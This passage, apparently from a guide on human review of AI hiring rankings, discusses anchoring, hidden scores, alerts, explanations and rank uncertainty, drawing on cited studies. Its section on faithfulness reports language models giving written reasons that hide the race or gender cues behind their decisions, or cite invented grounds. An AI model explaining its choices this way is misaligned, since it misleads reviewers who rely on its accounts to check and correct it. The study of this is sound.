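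Suppose both models give two applicants a 10% chance each. The first resembles many earlier applicants, so that estimate could be off by 2 percentage points, while the estimate for the second could be off by 10. The exploring model uses 12% and 20% instead, so it ranks the second applicant higher. It then learns from the result.

| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
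|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The company never interviewed some of the people the models chose, so the researchers estimated their results from similar applicants it did interview. The results also reflect whom the company decided to hire, not how well those people later did the job. Even so, the exploring model did only a little worse than the conventional model and much better than the recruiters.

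This supports reserving places for candidates whose scores are uncertain, which requires software that reports the uncertainty. It gives weaker support to choosing low scorers at random, since only one in 60 of them is suitable in the example. An employer should therefore reserve places in the human review rather than in interviews. Reviewers may also dismiss the low scorers' files quickly, particularly if they can see the scores.

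### Candidates without a score

Some candidates have no place in the ranking because the software could not score them. Greenhouse labels these candidates "Needs manual review" and has a filter that finds everyone with that label. Its *Operational readiness guide* says a person should review them fully, and advises employers to decide beforehand how recruiters will do this and document the decisions.

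Other products distinguish missing scores from low ones less clearly. According to a June 2023 Workday page, the company's skills-matching tool shows either "Low" or "Unable to Score" when an application is not in English, contains too little information about skills or comes in an unsupported format. A strong applicant with a German CV could therefore get the same "Low" label as a weak applicant with an English one.

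Jobvite's *Talent Fit* has separate filters for "Not Matches" and "No Match Run". It can read a PDF only if it contains text, so a scanned CV would presumably fail. Arcoro, another recruitment software company, has a tool that summarises résumés without scoring them. If the tool can't read a file, the summary button doesn't appear, and a recruiter going through a long list could easily overlook that.

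Medical screening illustrates how large the unscored group can be. In studies covered by *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage could not grade 3% to 24% of images. In another study, the software could not grade 36% of images, but an ophthalmologist found only 16% ungradable, so a person could read many images that the software couldn't.

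Patients with cataracts or small pupils are much more likely than others to get no result, because their images are harder to grade. In hiring, the applicants most at risk are probably those who write in another language, send scans or use unusual layouts, all of which have little to do with whether they can do most jobs.

Leaving out cases that software can't read can also make the software look better than it is, as *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* notes about eye images. Suppose the software can't read 100 of the 1,000 applications, and five of the 50 suitable people are among them. If the software puts 35 of the other 45 in the top 100, its recall is 78% when the employer ignores the unreadable applications and 70% when the employer includes them.

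A separate queue for candidates without scores prevents reviewers from mistaking a missing score for a bad one, but reviewers may never check it. An employer can avoid this by reviewing everyone in the queue before sending any invitations. Clinics often take another photograph when the first can't be graded, and an employer can just as easily ask an applicant for a readable file.

### Dividing twenty hours of reading

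Suppose the employer in the example can find 20 hours for reading, which is enough for 240 files at five minutes each. Besides the 1,000 ranked applicants, there are now 30 whose files the software could not score. They are as likely to be suitable as anyone in the original pool, at 5%. As before, five of the suitable applicants are at positions 101 to 200. The employer might divide its time like this:

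| Files | Number read | Time | Suitable people expected | Reading time per suitable person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 100 | 8 h 20 min | 35 | 14 minutes |
| Unscored | 30 | 2 h 30 min | 1.5 | 1 h 40 min |
| Borderline, from positions 101 to 200 | 60 | 5 h | 3 | 1 h 40 min |
| Random, from the lower 900 | 50 | 4 h 10 min | 0.8 | 5 hours |

Each unscored applicant is three times as likely to be suitable as a random applicant from the lower 900, because the software ranked the lower 900 low and nothing is known against the unscored applicants.

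Reading random files finds the fewest suitable people for the time spent. In the same 4 hours 10 minutes, reviewers could read the remaining 40 borderline files and ten others, and expect to find about two suitable people instead of 0.8. But random files let the employer estimate roughly how many good applicants the ranking misses. The employer can't know in advance that the borderline group contains five suitable people, and if the ranking is much worse than the employer believes, reviewers can discover this only by reading files from further down.

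If an employer has only 8 hours 20 minutes, each random file it reviews takes the place of one in the top 100, so it has room for only a handful unless it finds more time.

The other possibility is to read faster. Li and colleagues cite a study of software engineering recruitment in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds per résumé. At that speed, one person could look at all 1,000 applications in about 8 hours 40 minutes, only slightly longer than it takes to read 100 at five minutes each.

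To find 35 suitable people this way, the reader would have to recognise 70% of the 50 while spending half a minute on each candidate. If the reader also wrongly accepted one in ten of the other 950, the 35 would be mixed with 95 unsuitable people. Li and colleagues' data cast doubt on quick human judgement, because among the applicants the company interviewed, those whom recruiters were most inclined to select were no more likely to be hired than the rest.

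With a fast first look, a person would at least see every file, unlike with a random sample. But half a minute on a long CV may not satisfy the UK rule that a reviewer must consider every candidate.

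## Choosing when the reviewer sees the score

A reviewer who opens every file may still dismiss the low scorers quickly because the score is the first thing on the screen. Psychologists call the influence of an initial number on later judgments "anchoring". An employer can try to weaken it by changing when the score appears, and has four main options. Suppose applicant 640 has a score of 38 out of 100, and a reviewer who hadn't seen the score would call the applicant suitable.

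| When the score appears | What happens with number 640 | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | The reviewer sees 38, reads the file and decides | The final decision only |
| After a first judgement | The reviewer reads the file, marks it "suitable", sees 38, and keeps or changes the mark | Both judgements |
| Only on conflict | The reviewer marks the file "suitable", and 38 appears because it conflicts with the mark | Both judgements where there was a conflict, and one elsewhere |
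| Never | The reviewer reads the file and decides | One judgement made without the score |

You can't tell from an override rate or a log of final decisions whether reviewers checked the scores or just accepted them. Researchers who study advice often use the second option for this reason. As *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains, comparing people's first and final judgements lets researchers measure how much people relied on the AI.

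### The pull of a first number

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 312 people recruited online saw a number either before or after the material they had to judge. The researchers measured how far each person's estimate moved from that number toward the true value, as a fraction of the distance between the two. A result of 0 means that the person repeated the number, and 1 means that they reached the true value. The average was 0.51 when the number came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards. If the number shown were 40 and the true value 80, those averages would correspond to estimates of about 60 and 67. Showing the number later reduced its influence but didn't eliminate it.

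*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar test in pathology, in which people estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue with and without AI. On average they moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, so someone whose estimate was 30% when the AI's was 50% would end up near 40%. They moved closer to the AI's estimate under time pressure, which is when employers most want to use scores.

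Moving halfway can be sensible, since the average of two reasonable estimates is often better than either. But it does harm when the score is wrong or the employer wanted an independent opinion. Zhao and Wei also warn that reviewers who see a score can put more effort into confirming it and less into assessing the evidence themselves.

### Making people think first

Medicine has long used checklists and pauses to interrupt hasty diagnoses. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried the same approach with AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or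 click a button to see it.

| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI delayed or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, 64% of answers followed it if the suggestion appeared immediately, compared with 48% under the other three designs. Those designs undid a little under half of the damage from wrong advice. They produced no real gain over all questions, so losses on correct suggestions probably offset most of the gains on wrong ones.

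Answering first worked no better than waiting or asking, which suggests that the pause mattered more than writing down an answer. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best, so an employer that introduces such a step will probably get complaints. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied the same question with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's assessment immediately. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the assessment and could revise their diagnosis.

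When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its result from the start agreed 71% of the time, and those who judged first agreed 65% of the time. Nearly all of the difference came from findings that weren't critical to the animal's health, so the radiologists may have thought harder about the serious ones regardless of when they saw the AI's result. On findings where experts usually agree, those who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was about the same, at 90% and 91%.

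The flags switched on at an AI confidence of 60% and had a large effect near that threshold. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below it and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who made their own judgment first reported 25% and 40%. Red, amber and green tiers could easily create a similar gap between two applicants whose scores are almost identical.

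Judging first took no measurable extra time, at about 190 seconds per image in both groups, though 19 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. The bigger problem was that people who judged first hardly ever reconsidered. They changed 70 of 10,560 judgements, which was 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was right 94% of the time, so they ignored a good deal of useful advice. If an employer's reviewers behave like this, showing them the score after they judge has almost no effect, and the employer could just as well hide it.

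Radiologists who saw the AI's score immediately also agreed more with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.55, compared with 0.49 for the others. Some of that agreement presumably came from everyone having seen the same number, though an employer might welcome it as consistency.

### Newer tests disagree

Two later experiments with physicians support different conclusions. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians made the best diagnoses when they received the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis, and the worst when they received no advice. Those who made their own diagnosis first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

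Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026) had 70 US physicians work through written cases. The physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when the AI gave its opinion after theirs, and 85% when it gave its opinion before. The three-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of ten points. But the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient. It also took slightly less time per case (631 seconds against 688), though this could also be chance.

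The quality of the AI probably explains part of the disagreement. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored about 87%, so physicians who stayed close to it did well. Anchoring improves decisions when the advice is good, but an employer seldom knows whether its scores are more accurate than its reviewers' judgments, and the scores of suitable people near the bottom of a ranking are wrong by definition. The case for having reviewers judge candidates before seeing the scores is therefore stronger in hiring than in these trials.

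In the trial, the AI also anchored on the physicians' answers. Physicians in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An employer that uses a language model should therefore calculate and store the score before the model has access to the reviewer's opinion.

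Late advice can also annoy people. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors, argues that late advice makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten senior experts' sense of authority. That may be one reason the veterinary radiologists changed so little.

The best evidence for showing reviewers a report early in hiring comes from *Better Together* (2025). Recruiters who saw a report on an AI-run interview shortlisted candidates who were much more likely to pass a final blind interview than those other recruiters chose from résumés alone. In one comparison, 62% of the candidates they shortlisted had at least mid-level ratings on all three technical skills, against 32% of those chosen from résumés.

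But the report gave these recruiters evidence not found in a résumé. A score calculated from the résumé the reviewer is about to read adds much less. It makes sense to show new evidence, such as interview answers or test results, from the start, and to hold back a score that only summarises the résumé.

The form for the first judgement should include an "unsure" option. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who see AI advice become less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. If reviewers can record doubt before they see the score, the employer will know which files should get a second reader.

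### Alerts in German breast screening

The third option, showing the score only when it conflicts with the reviewer's judgement, has been tested on a large scale in Germany's breast screening programme. Two radiologists read every scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses it and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The PRAIM study, reported by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI software.

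The software combines two of the four sequences. It labels scans "normal" if it classifies them as clearly unsuspicious, and radiologists see this label in their worklist before they open the scan. It shows nothing at first for scans it classifies as highly suspicious. If the radiologist judges such a scan unsuspicious, the software shows an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist can accept or reject the alert.

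| Stage, for women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the software | Number |
|---|---|
| All women in the group | 260,739 |
| Software rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist passed the scan and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman had a recall for further tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, so they didn't treat them as orders. About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, and these 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues state that radiologists would have missed them without the alerts, although the second radiologist might have caught some. Finding out how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct will take two to three years of follow-up.

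After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalls were no more frequent. Use of the software was not randomised, because radiologists chose whether to use it for each scan. Some used it to read the scans labelled "normal", then switched to other software for the rest. The researchers changed their analysis to correct for this, but they can't be certain they corrected for everything. The comparison also covers the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the alerts.

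The "normal" label is closer to a low score in hiring. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with the label, 30 seconds on unlabelled scans and 99 seconds on those with alerts. Scans without visible problems would take less time anyway, but Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the label may reduce false alarms through automation bias.

Among scans that the software considered normal, radiologists who used it found 20 cancers, or one in about 7,700. When neither radiologist used it, they found 25, or one in about 4,300. The difference is of borderline statistical significance and the groups weren't randomised, but we would expect such a difference if the label caused radiologists to miss a few cancers. But both groups sent about 5% of these scans for discussion, so the label didn't make radiologists noticeably less willing to raise a concern.

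These one-way alerts can lead a radiologist to look again at a scan they have passed, but never to drop a suspicion. The CV Priority Sorter's conflict prompt, by contrast, appears whenever a mark and a score differ sharply. One-way alerts are better for suitable people near the bottom of a ranking, because no alert will discourage a reviewer who wants to choose number 640. But they don't help if the reviewer rejects number 640, because the low score matches the rejection and no alert appears.

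In the example of 1,000 applicants, suppose reviewers judge the top 100 without seeing scores. They correctly reject the 65 unsuitable applicants but also reject seven of the 35 suitable ones. If every rejection triggered an alert, seven of the 72 alerts would be correct, about the same proportion as in PRAIM. At two minutes each, the second looks would take 2 hours 24 minutes. If they corrected every mistake, that would be about 21 minutes per suitable applicant recovered, far less than searching the bottom 900 would take.

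### Keeping the score from the reviewer

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses the fourth option. People waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, can ask for an advance. A model estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent and refers the riskiest to a member of staff, who approves or declines them. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its public record of the tool, staff receive "a blend of high risk and control group referrals". The control group is a random sample of requests. DWP doesn't give staff a risk rating or tell them that the model made the referral.

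Not telling staff which requests the model flagged also makes the model easier to evaluate. DWP found it about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the random sample. If staff had known which requests were flagged, they might have looked harder for fraud in those and inflated the figure.

Staff still have some reason to suspect any request that is referred to them. How much the random cases weaken that suspicion depends on how many there are, which DWP's record doesn't include. Suppose staff would decline 30% of flagged requests and 10% of random ones. If one referral in ten is random, they would decline 28% of all referrals, so they could reasonably treat any referral as suspect. If half are random, the share falls to 20%. Adding random cases also delays more honest claimants. The median delay is one day for flagged requests that staff approve, and random ones presumably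 wait about as long.

Hiding the rating doesn't make the choice of cases fair. DWP's fairness assessment, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers the year to March 2025. The model flagged some older age groups more often, although staff were less likely to find those referrals correct. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often, but staff were no more likely to decline them than to decline UK nationals. DWP considered the risk of unfair treatment minimal but said it would retrain the model.

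*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the model was still in use in April 2026. Staff had declined about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million. In October a minister told MPs that DWP doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The minister didn't say that DWP had stopped using the advances model, and a check before payment may not count as a fraud investigation.

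An organisation can test whether the source of material is hidden from its reviewers by asking them to guess it. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists reviewed diagnostic material that came from either a junior colleague or an AI. They named the source correctly in 27% of cases, got it wrong in 25% and were unsure in the rest, so the concealment worked. DWP could ask its staff the same question about a few hundred referrals.

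Hiding scores is also a safe way to try out a new system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how researchers ran Google's software on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the software's threshold needed resetting. An employer could run its ranking for one hiring round without showing reviewers the scores, then compare it with decisions the scores couldn't have influenced.

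### When the order gives the score away

Hiding the score achieves little if the software still sorts by it. A reviewer who opens the third file of 1,000 knows that the software rated it highly, and one who opens the 640th knows that it received a low rating. Reviewers using a ranked list therefore have an idea of the software's rating before they judge a file. In PRAIM, the worklist labels similarly influenced radiologists' choice of software before they had opened a scan.

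One remedy is to shuffle the files within a batch. If reviewers read all of the top 100 in shuffled order, they find the same 35 suitable people in the same 8 hours 20 minutes. But they have to finish the batch, as with any shuffled tier, and they will soon realise that they are reading the top 100 unless the employer mixes in lower-ranked files, as DWP does with its random cases.

Including 20 random files from the lower 900 adds 1 hour 40 minutes of reading, and five in six files still come from the top 100. Including 100 random files makes the batch half and half, so a reviewer can infer much less about an applicant from their presence in it. But this doubles the reading time and yields fewer than two extra suitable people.

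The other remedy is for the reviewer to skim every file first, in random order. At one minute per file, 1,000 files take 16 hours 40 minutes. The reviewer marks each one "yes", "no" or "unsure", and only then sees the ranking and chooses 100 files to read in full. The total is 25 hours, three times as long as reading the top 100 alone but less than a third of the 83 hours it would take to read every file in full. Every applicant gets a first opinion that the ranking could not have influenced.

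Delaying the scores has almost no downside when the pool is small, because the employer loses only the chance to see the most promising people first. An employer with 60 applicants needs five hours to read all the applications in any order, so it can shuffle them, collect first judgements and then reveal the scores.

No study seems to have directly compared a shuffled list with a ranked list whose scores are hidden. Fogliato and colleagues reshuffled the X-rays for each participant as a precaution, not to test the effect of shuffling. Separate evidence that position and numbers seen early both influence people makes a benefit from shuffling likely, but its size is unknown.

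## Choosing what explanation and uncertainty to show

When a reviewer disagrees with a score, the number alone doesn't help them work out whether the score or their own judgment is wrong, so many ranking systems also show an explanation. Some kinds of explanation are much easier to check than others.

Suppose applicant 640, who scored 38, wants to be a warehouse shift supervisor. The job requires three years of supervising staff, a forklift licence and experience with stock-control software. She spent one year as a deputy supervisor and then four years running a night team of 14. Her CV lists the second job as "line lead", and the software hasn't counted it as supervision.

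| Kind of explanation | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Bare score | 38 out of 100 |
| Features | Forklift licence +9, stock-control software +6, too little supervision −21 |
| Counterfactual | "With two more years' experience as a supervisor, she would rank in the top 100" |
| Evidence for each criterion | Licence: met, "forklift licence, 2021". Software: met, "daily stock counts in SAP". Supervision: one year of three, "deputy supervisor, 2019"; not counted, "line lead, nights, team of 14, 2020–2024" |
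| Written rationale | "A dependable warehouse worker with a valid licence, but she lacks the leadership experience this role needs" |

A common way to produce the feature list is to hide part of the CV and score the rest. If hiding the licence lowers the score from 38 to 29, the licence was worth 9 points. A counterfactual describes a small change that would have led to a different result. For the last two kinds, a language model can pick out passages about each requirement or write a paragraph about the applicant.

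The reviewer can see from the feature list or the counterfactual that supervision is the problem, but still has to search the CV to find the mistake. The quoted evidence shows the overlooked job. The rationale repeats the mistake confidently and includes nothing to check it against.

### Why a written rationale may not match the score

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the system reached its result. An explanation can be well written and plausible without being faithful.

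In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models read real IT résumés and decide which applicants to interview. They changed only the details that signalled race or gender. Although the instructions warned against bias, interview rates differed by up to 12% in favour of Black and female applicants once the researchers added details such as a company's name and culture. Changing the race or gender signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its written reasoning on those résumés never mentioned race or gender. A reviewer normally sees only one version of each résumé, so reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed the problem.

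Models also give untrue reasons for their choices. When Castleman and colleagues asked models to choose between equally qualified applicants, some models cited "better formatting" although the résumés had similar formatting.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes a respectable case that models' explanations can be faithful. Its premise is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. The researchers gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether an employee was likely to leave. Other language models then predicted the first model's answer for a slightly different person, with and without its explanation.

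The measure is the gain in observers' accuracy from seeing the explanation, divided by the largest gain possible. If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, they gain 10 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so the explanations contained information. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all the observers to the wrong prediction.

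In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those from other models, even stronger ones. This matters for ranking systems in which one program calculates the score and a separate language model explains it. For example, a tool that compares vectors doesn't produce reasons in words, so any written explanation beside its score is another system's interpretation.

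Asking a model for better explanations may only make them sound better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models gave more faithful counterfactuals, but one style of prompt made them closer to human reasoning but less faithful. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), where models judged whether two database records described the same thing, the features a model named often didn't fit the counterfactual it gave. Methods that analysed the model from outside were more reliable, but needed far more computing.

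A reviewer can still check the claims in a rationale against the CV. For example, applicant 640's CV disproves the claim "She lacks leadership experience", regardless of what produced the score.

### Biased suggestions with a reason attached

Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, tested whether counterfactuals protect people from biased suggestions. Participants played hiring managers and chose between two candidates 60 times. They saw each candidate's photograph and marks for experience, education, references and soft skills. They made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with suggestions and the last 20 alone.

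When a pair included a man and a woman, the suggestion favoured the man for some participants and the woman for others. Half the participants also saw a counterfactual, such as a statement that the other candidate would have won with a higher mark for education. After the researchers removed careless responses, 294 participants remained.

Participants followed about 70% of the suggestions when the candidates were comparable, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Counterfactuals did not significantly change how often they followed suggestions or how much they trusted the system. Only eight people reported noticing any systematic bias. Another 51 guessed at how the system worked, for example that it preferred candidates with better education or those on the left of the screen.

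The counterfactuals were false, which probably explains part of this. Gender had determined every suggestion for a mixed pair, so a better mark for education would not have changed any of them. A faithful counterfactual would have been "if this candidate were a man", which many more people would surely have noticed. The experiment therefore tested plausible but unfaithful explanations, which reviewers may well meet in practice, rather than counterfactuals at their best. Kuhl and Bush cite a clinical study in which counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21% compared with feature scores.

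The suggestions also influenced the last 20 decisions. People who had seen no explanations now leaned towards the gender that the system had favoured, while people who had seen counterfactuals leaned the other way. An employer wouldn't want either lean. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance, perhaps unconsciously, but they didn't test this. The result comes from only 130 people, about 30 in each group, because the researchers counted only choices between candidates with equal total marks. It needs repeating before anyone designs a screen around it.

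### Accurate explanations that make bias look neutral

Faithful explanations can fail too. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 members of the public to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Software suggested an answer for each biography, and its six errors all followed gender stereotypes. It labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

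The researchers built two models that gave the same 14 suggestions. One relied on job-relevant words, such as "research" and "students", and the other on words associated with gender, such as "she" and "husband". Some participants saw the job-relevant words highlighted, some saw the gendered words highlighted, and others saw no highlighting. Both models were simple enough that the highlighting accurately showed which words each had used.

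| | No highlighting | Job-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59% | 57% | 58% |
| Fairness rating of the software, out of 5 | Not asked | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Difference between men's and women's error rates | 19 percentage points | Larger | Smaller |

Neither kind of highlighting made people more accurate. The small differences in the first row could be chance, and anyone who accepted every suggestion would also have got 57%.

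Highlighting shifted errors between men and women without reducing their number. People overrode the software 4.5 percentage points more often when they saw gendered words highlighted than when they saw job-relevant words highlighted, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, the university's summary by Gallaga. The gap between how often they mistook women and men professors for teachers fell from 19 percentage points to 10. People rejected wrong suggestions somewhat more readily than correct ones, but neither kind of highlighting made them better at telling the two apart.

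When people saw job-relevant words, they considered the software fairer and corrected fewer of its mistakes about men, although its suggestions were just as biased as before. In hiring, a feature list with "Python", "budget" and "degree" would look equally harmless, even if the ranking consistently undervalued women. A reviewer reading one file at a time can't see this kind of error, because finding it requires comparing results across many candidates.

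The participants weren't recruiters, and real explanations would often mix both kinds of word. But the experiment isolates the effect of the explanation unusually well, since the suggestions never changed.

### What HR managers understood

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested explanations on 410 HR managers in Germany. The managers first saw a plain dashboard of ranked applicants, modelled on a real product, and then the same dashboard with one of three additions: the important features, a "what if?" counterfactual or the system's general ranking criteria.

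The managers rated each dashboard for qualities such as usefulness and trustworthiness. They also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual statements, one of which was that the person in second place had more suitable skills.

| Addition | Average rating out of 5 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Important features | Rose from 3.10 to 3.31 | Rose among managers who rated their AI knowledge as high; no clear change among others |
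| "What if?" | Rose from 2.81 to 3.10 | Fell among managers with low AI knowledge; no clear change among others |
| Ranking criteria | Rose from 2.85 to 3.11 | Fell at every level of AI knowledge |

All three additions made managers like the dashboard more, but only one helped any of them understand it better. Even that gain is doubtful, because the high-knowledge managers in the features group started unusually low. They averaged 1.98 correct answers on the plain dashboard, compared with 2.29 and 2.48 for similar managers in the other groups, so part of their rise to 3.35 may simply be a return to normal.

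Everyone saw the plain dashboard first, so tiredness may have lowered some of the later scores. The extra information may also have led managers to answer "yes" or "no" when the right answer was "you can't tell". That mistake would be worrying in real hiring, where reviewers should notice when the screen doesn't justify a conclusion. However, the study measured how well managers read a dashboard, not whom they would have hired.

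These results are a reason not to choose an explanation by asking recruiters which one they like. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024) found that recruiters strongly preferred text to charts, partly because it felt more personal, but disagreed on how long the text should be. Their preference is useful for layout, but an unfaithful rationale is most persuasive as text, the format they favour.

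### How uncertain a rank is

An explanation describes one score, but a reviewer also needs to know how easily the order could have been different. Castleman and colleagues gave nine models pairs of résumés and let them answer that neither applicant was better. When one applicant had a single extra qualification, the models picked that applicant between 44% and 93% of the time. With three extra qualifications, the range was 73% to 99%. For most models, nearly all errors were failures to choose rather than choices of the weaker applicant. Newer models probably do better, but a ranked list always puts one applicant above the other and can't show that the two were too close to call.

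Suppose the applicant in position 8 has a score of 74 and the one in position 30 has 70. The software scores slightly altered versions of both CVs many times. For the first applicant, 95% of the scores fall between 70 and 78, and for the second, between 58 and 82. The second range contains the first. If the two applicants' scores vary independently and each follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the applicant in position 30 scores higher about 26% of the time.

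In *Humble AI in the real-world*, Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that applies this idea to every candidate in a pool. "Humble AI" means designing a system on the assumption that its predictions may be wrong, and looking for people it may have overlooked. The prototype hides random parts of each candidate's profile, scores what remains, and repeats this to get a spread of scores. It then draws one score per candidate from these spreads and sorts the candidates, repeating this many times to estimate the probability that each candidate takes each position.

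The prototype calculates two main figures from these probabilities. The expected rank is the candidate's average position. Rank entropy measures how widely the positions are spread, and is zero if the candidate always comes in the same place. The prototype calculates entropy by multiplying each position's probability by the logarithm of that probability, adding up the results and reversing the sign.

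To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only a few positions came up for the two applicants:

| | Applicant in position 8 | Applicant in position 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in the simulation | 5th (25%), 8th (50%), 11th (25%) | 4th, 12th, 40th and 80th (25% each) |
| Expected rank | 8 | 34 |
| Rank entropy, using natural logarithms | 1.04 | 1.39 |

The second applicant's expected rank is slightly worse than the original position, because someone near the top has more room to fall than to rise. Sorting by expected rank alone would move this applicant down, despite a one in four chance of coming 4th. The prototype compensates by listing high-entropy candidates in a second table. The recruiter can change how many of these candidates to see and switch back to the ordinary ranking.

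Nair and colleagues tried the method on real job adverts and anonymised profiles from a hiring platform, assuming 1,000 candidates per job and a recruiter who sees 50. Based on their similarity figures for 16 adverts, the original top 50 and the top 50 by expected rank typically shared about 13 candidates. The two lists shared 41 candidates for one advert and none for another.

This could mean that the original ranking was fragile, or that hiding parts of a profile removes information that a sensible ranking needs. Nobody knows the true order of real applicants, so the data can't show which explanation is right. In a simulation with a known order, averaging the ranks brought them closer to the truth. But the researchers drew the simulated scores from around each candidate's true value, so averaging was bound to help. Real errors may all go in the same direction, in which case averaging wouldn't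 remove them.

A display of uncertainty can reveal unstable scores, but not scores that are consistently wrong. For example, if the software never recognises "line lead" as supervision, it will probably give Applicant 640 a low score every time it repeats the calculation. Her range will be narrow and her entropy low, so she won't appear in the second table.

The researchers showed the prototype to 30 recruiters, HR specialists and policymakers in a half-day workshop. The specialists liked the main idea, but said that recruiters have little time for detailed reviews. They also said that reviewers infer qualities a CV doesn't state, such as structured thinking from a focus on results, and that software would probably miss these. One participant objected to the second table because a reader might mistake doubt about the software for doubt about the candidates. Nair and colleagues may therefore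 merge the two tables. They have not yet tested whether the display leads to better choices.

A simpler screen could group candidates whose ranges overlap heavily and label the group "order uncertain". This would discourage reviewers from treating position 8 as clearly better than position 30, and they wouldn't have to interpret an entropy of 1.39.

### When checking is quicker than starting again

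The best evidence that explanations can help comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), which argues that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task themselves or accepting the answer. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze and the explanation, and the money at stake, affected how often participants accepted wrong answers.

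Explanations work well for mazes, because checking whether a suggested route hits a wall is much easier than finding a route. Most explanations in hiring are harder to check. To check "too little supervision −21", a reviewer has to read the CV, which the score was meant to spare them. Highlighted words have the same weakness. In the biography experiment, people could quickly see that the software had used "she", but they still had to work out the person's occupation themselves.

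Quoted evidence is the closest equivalent to a maze route. If checking three short passages takes one minute and reading the file takes five, a reviewer could check the 900 low-scoring applicants in 15 hours instead of 75. Fifteen hours is still a lot, and a regulator might not accept one minute per applicant as proper consideration, but checking passages is a far better use of that minute than reading a rationale.

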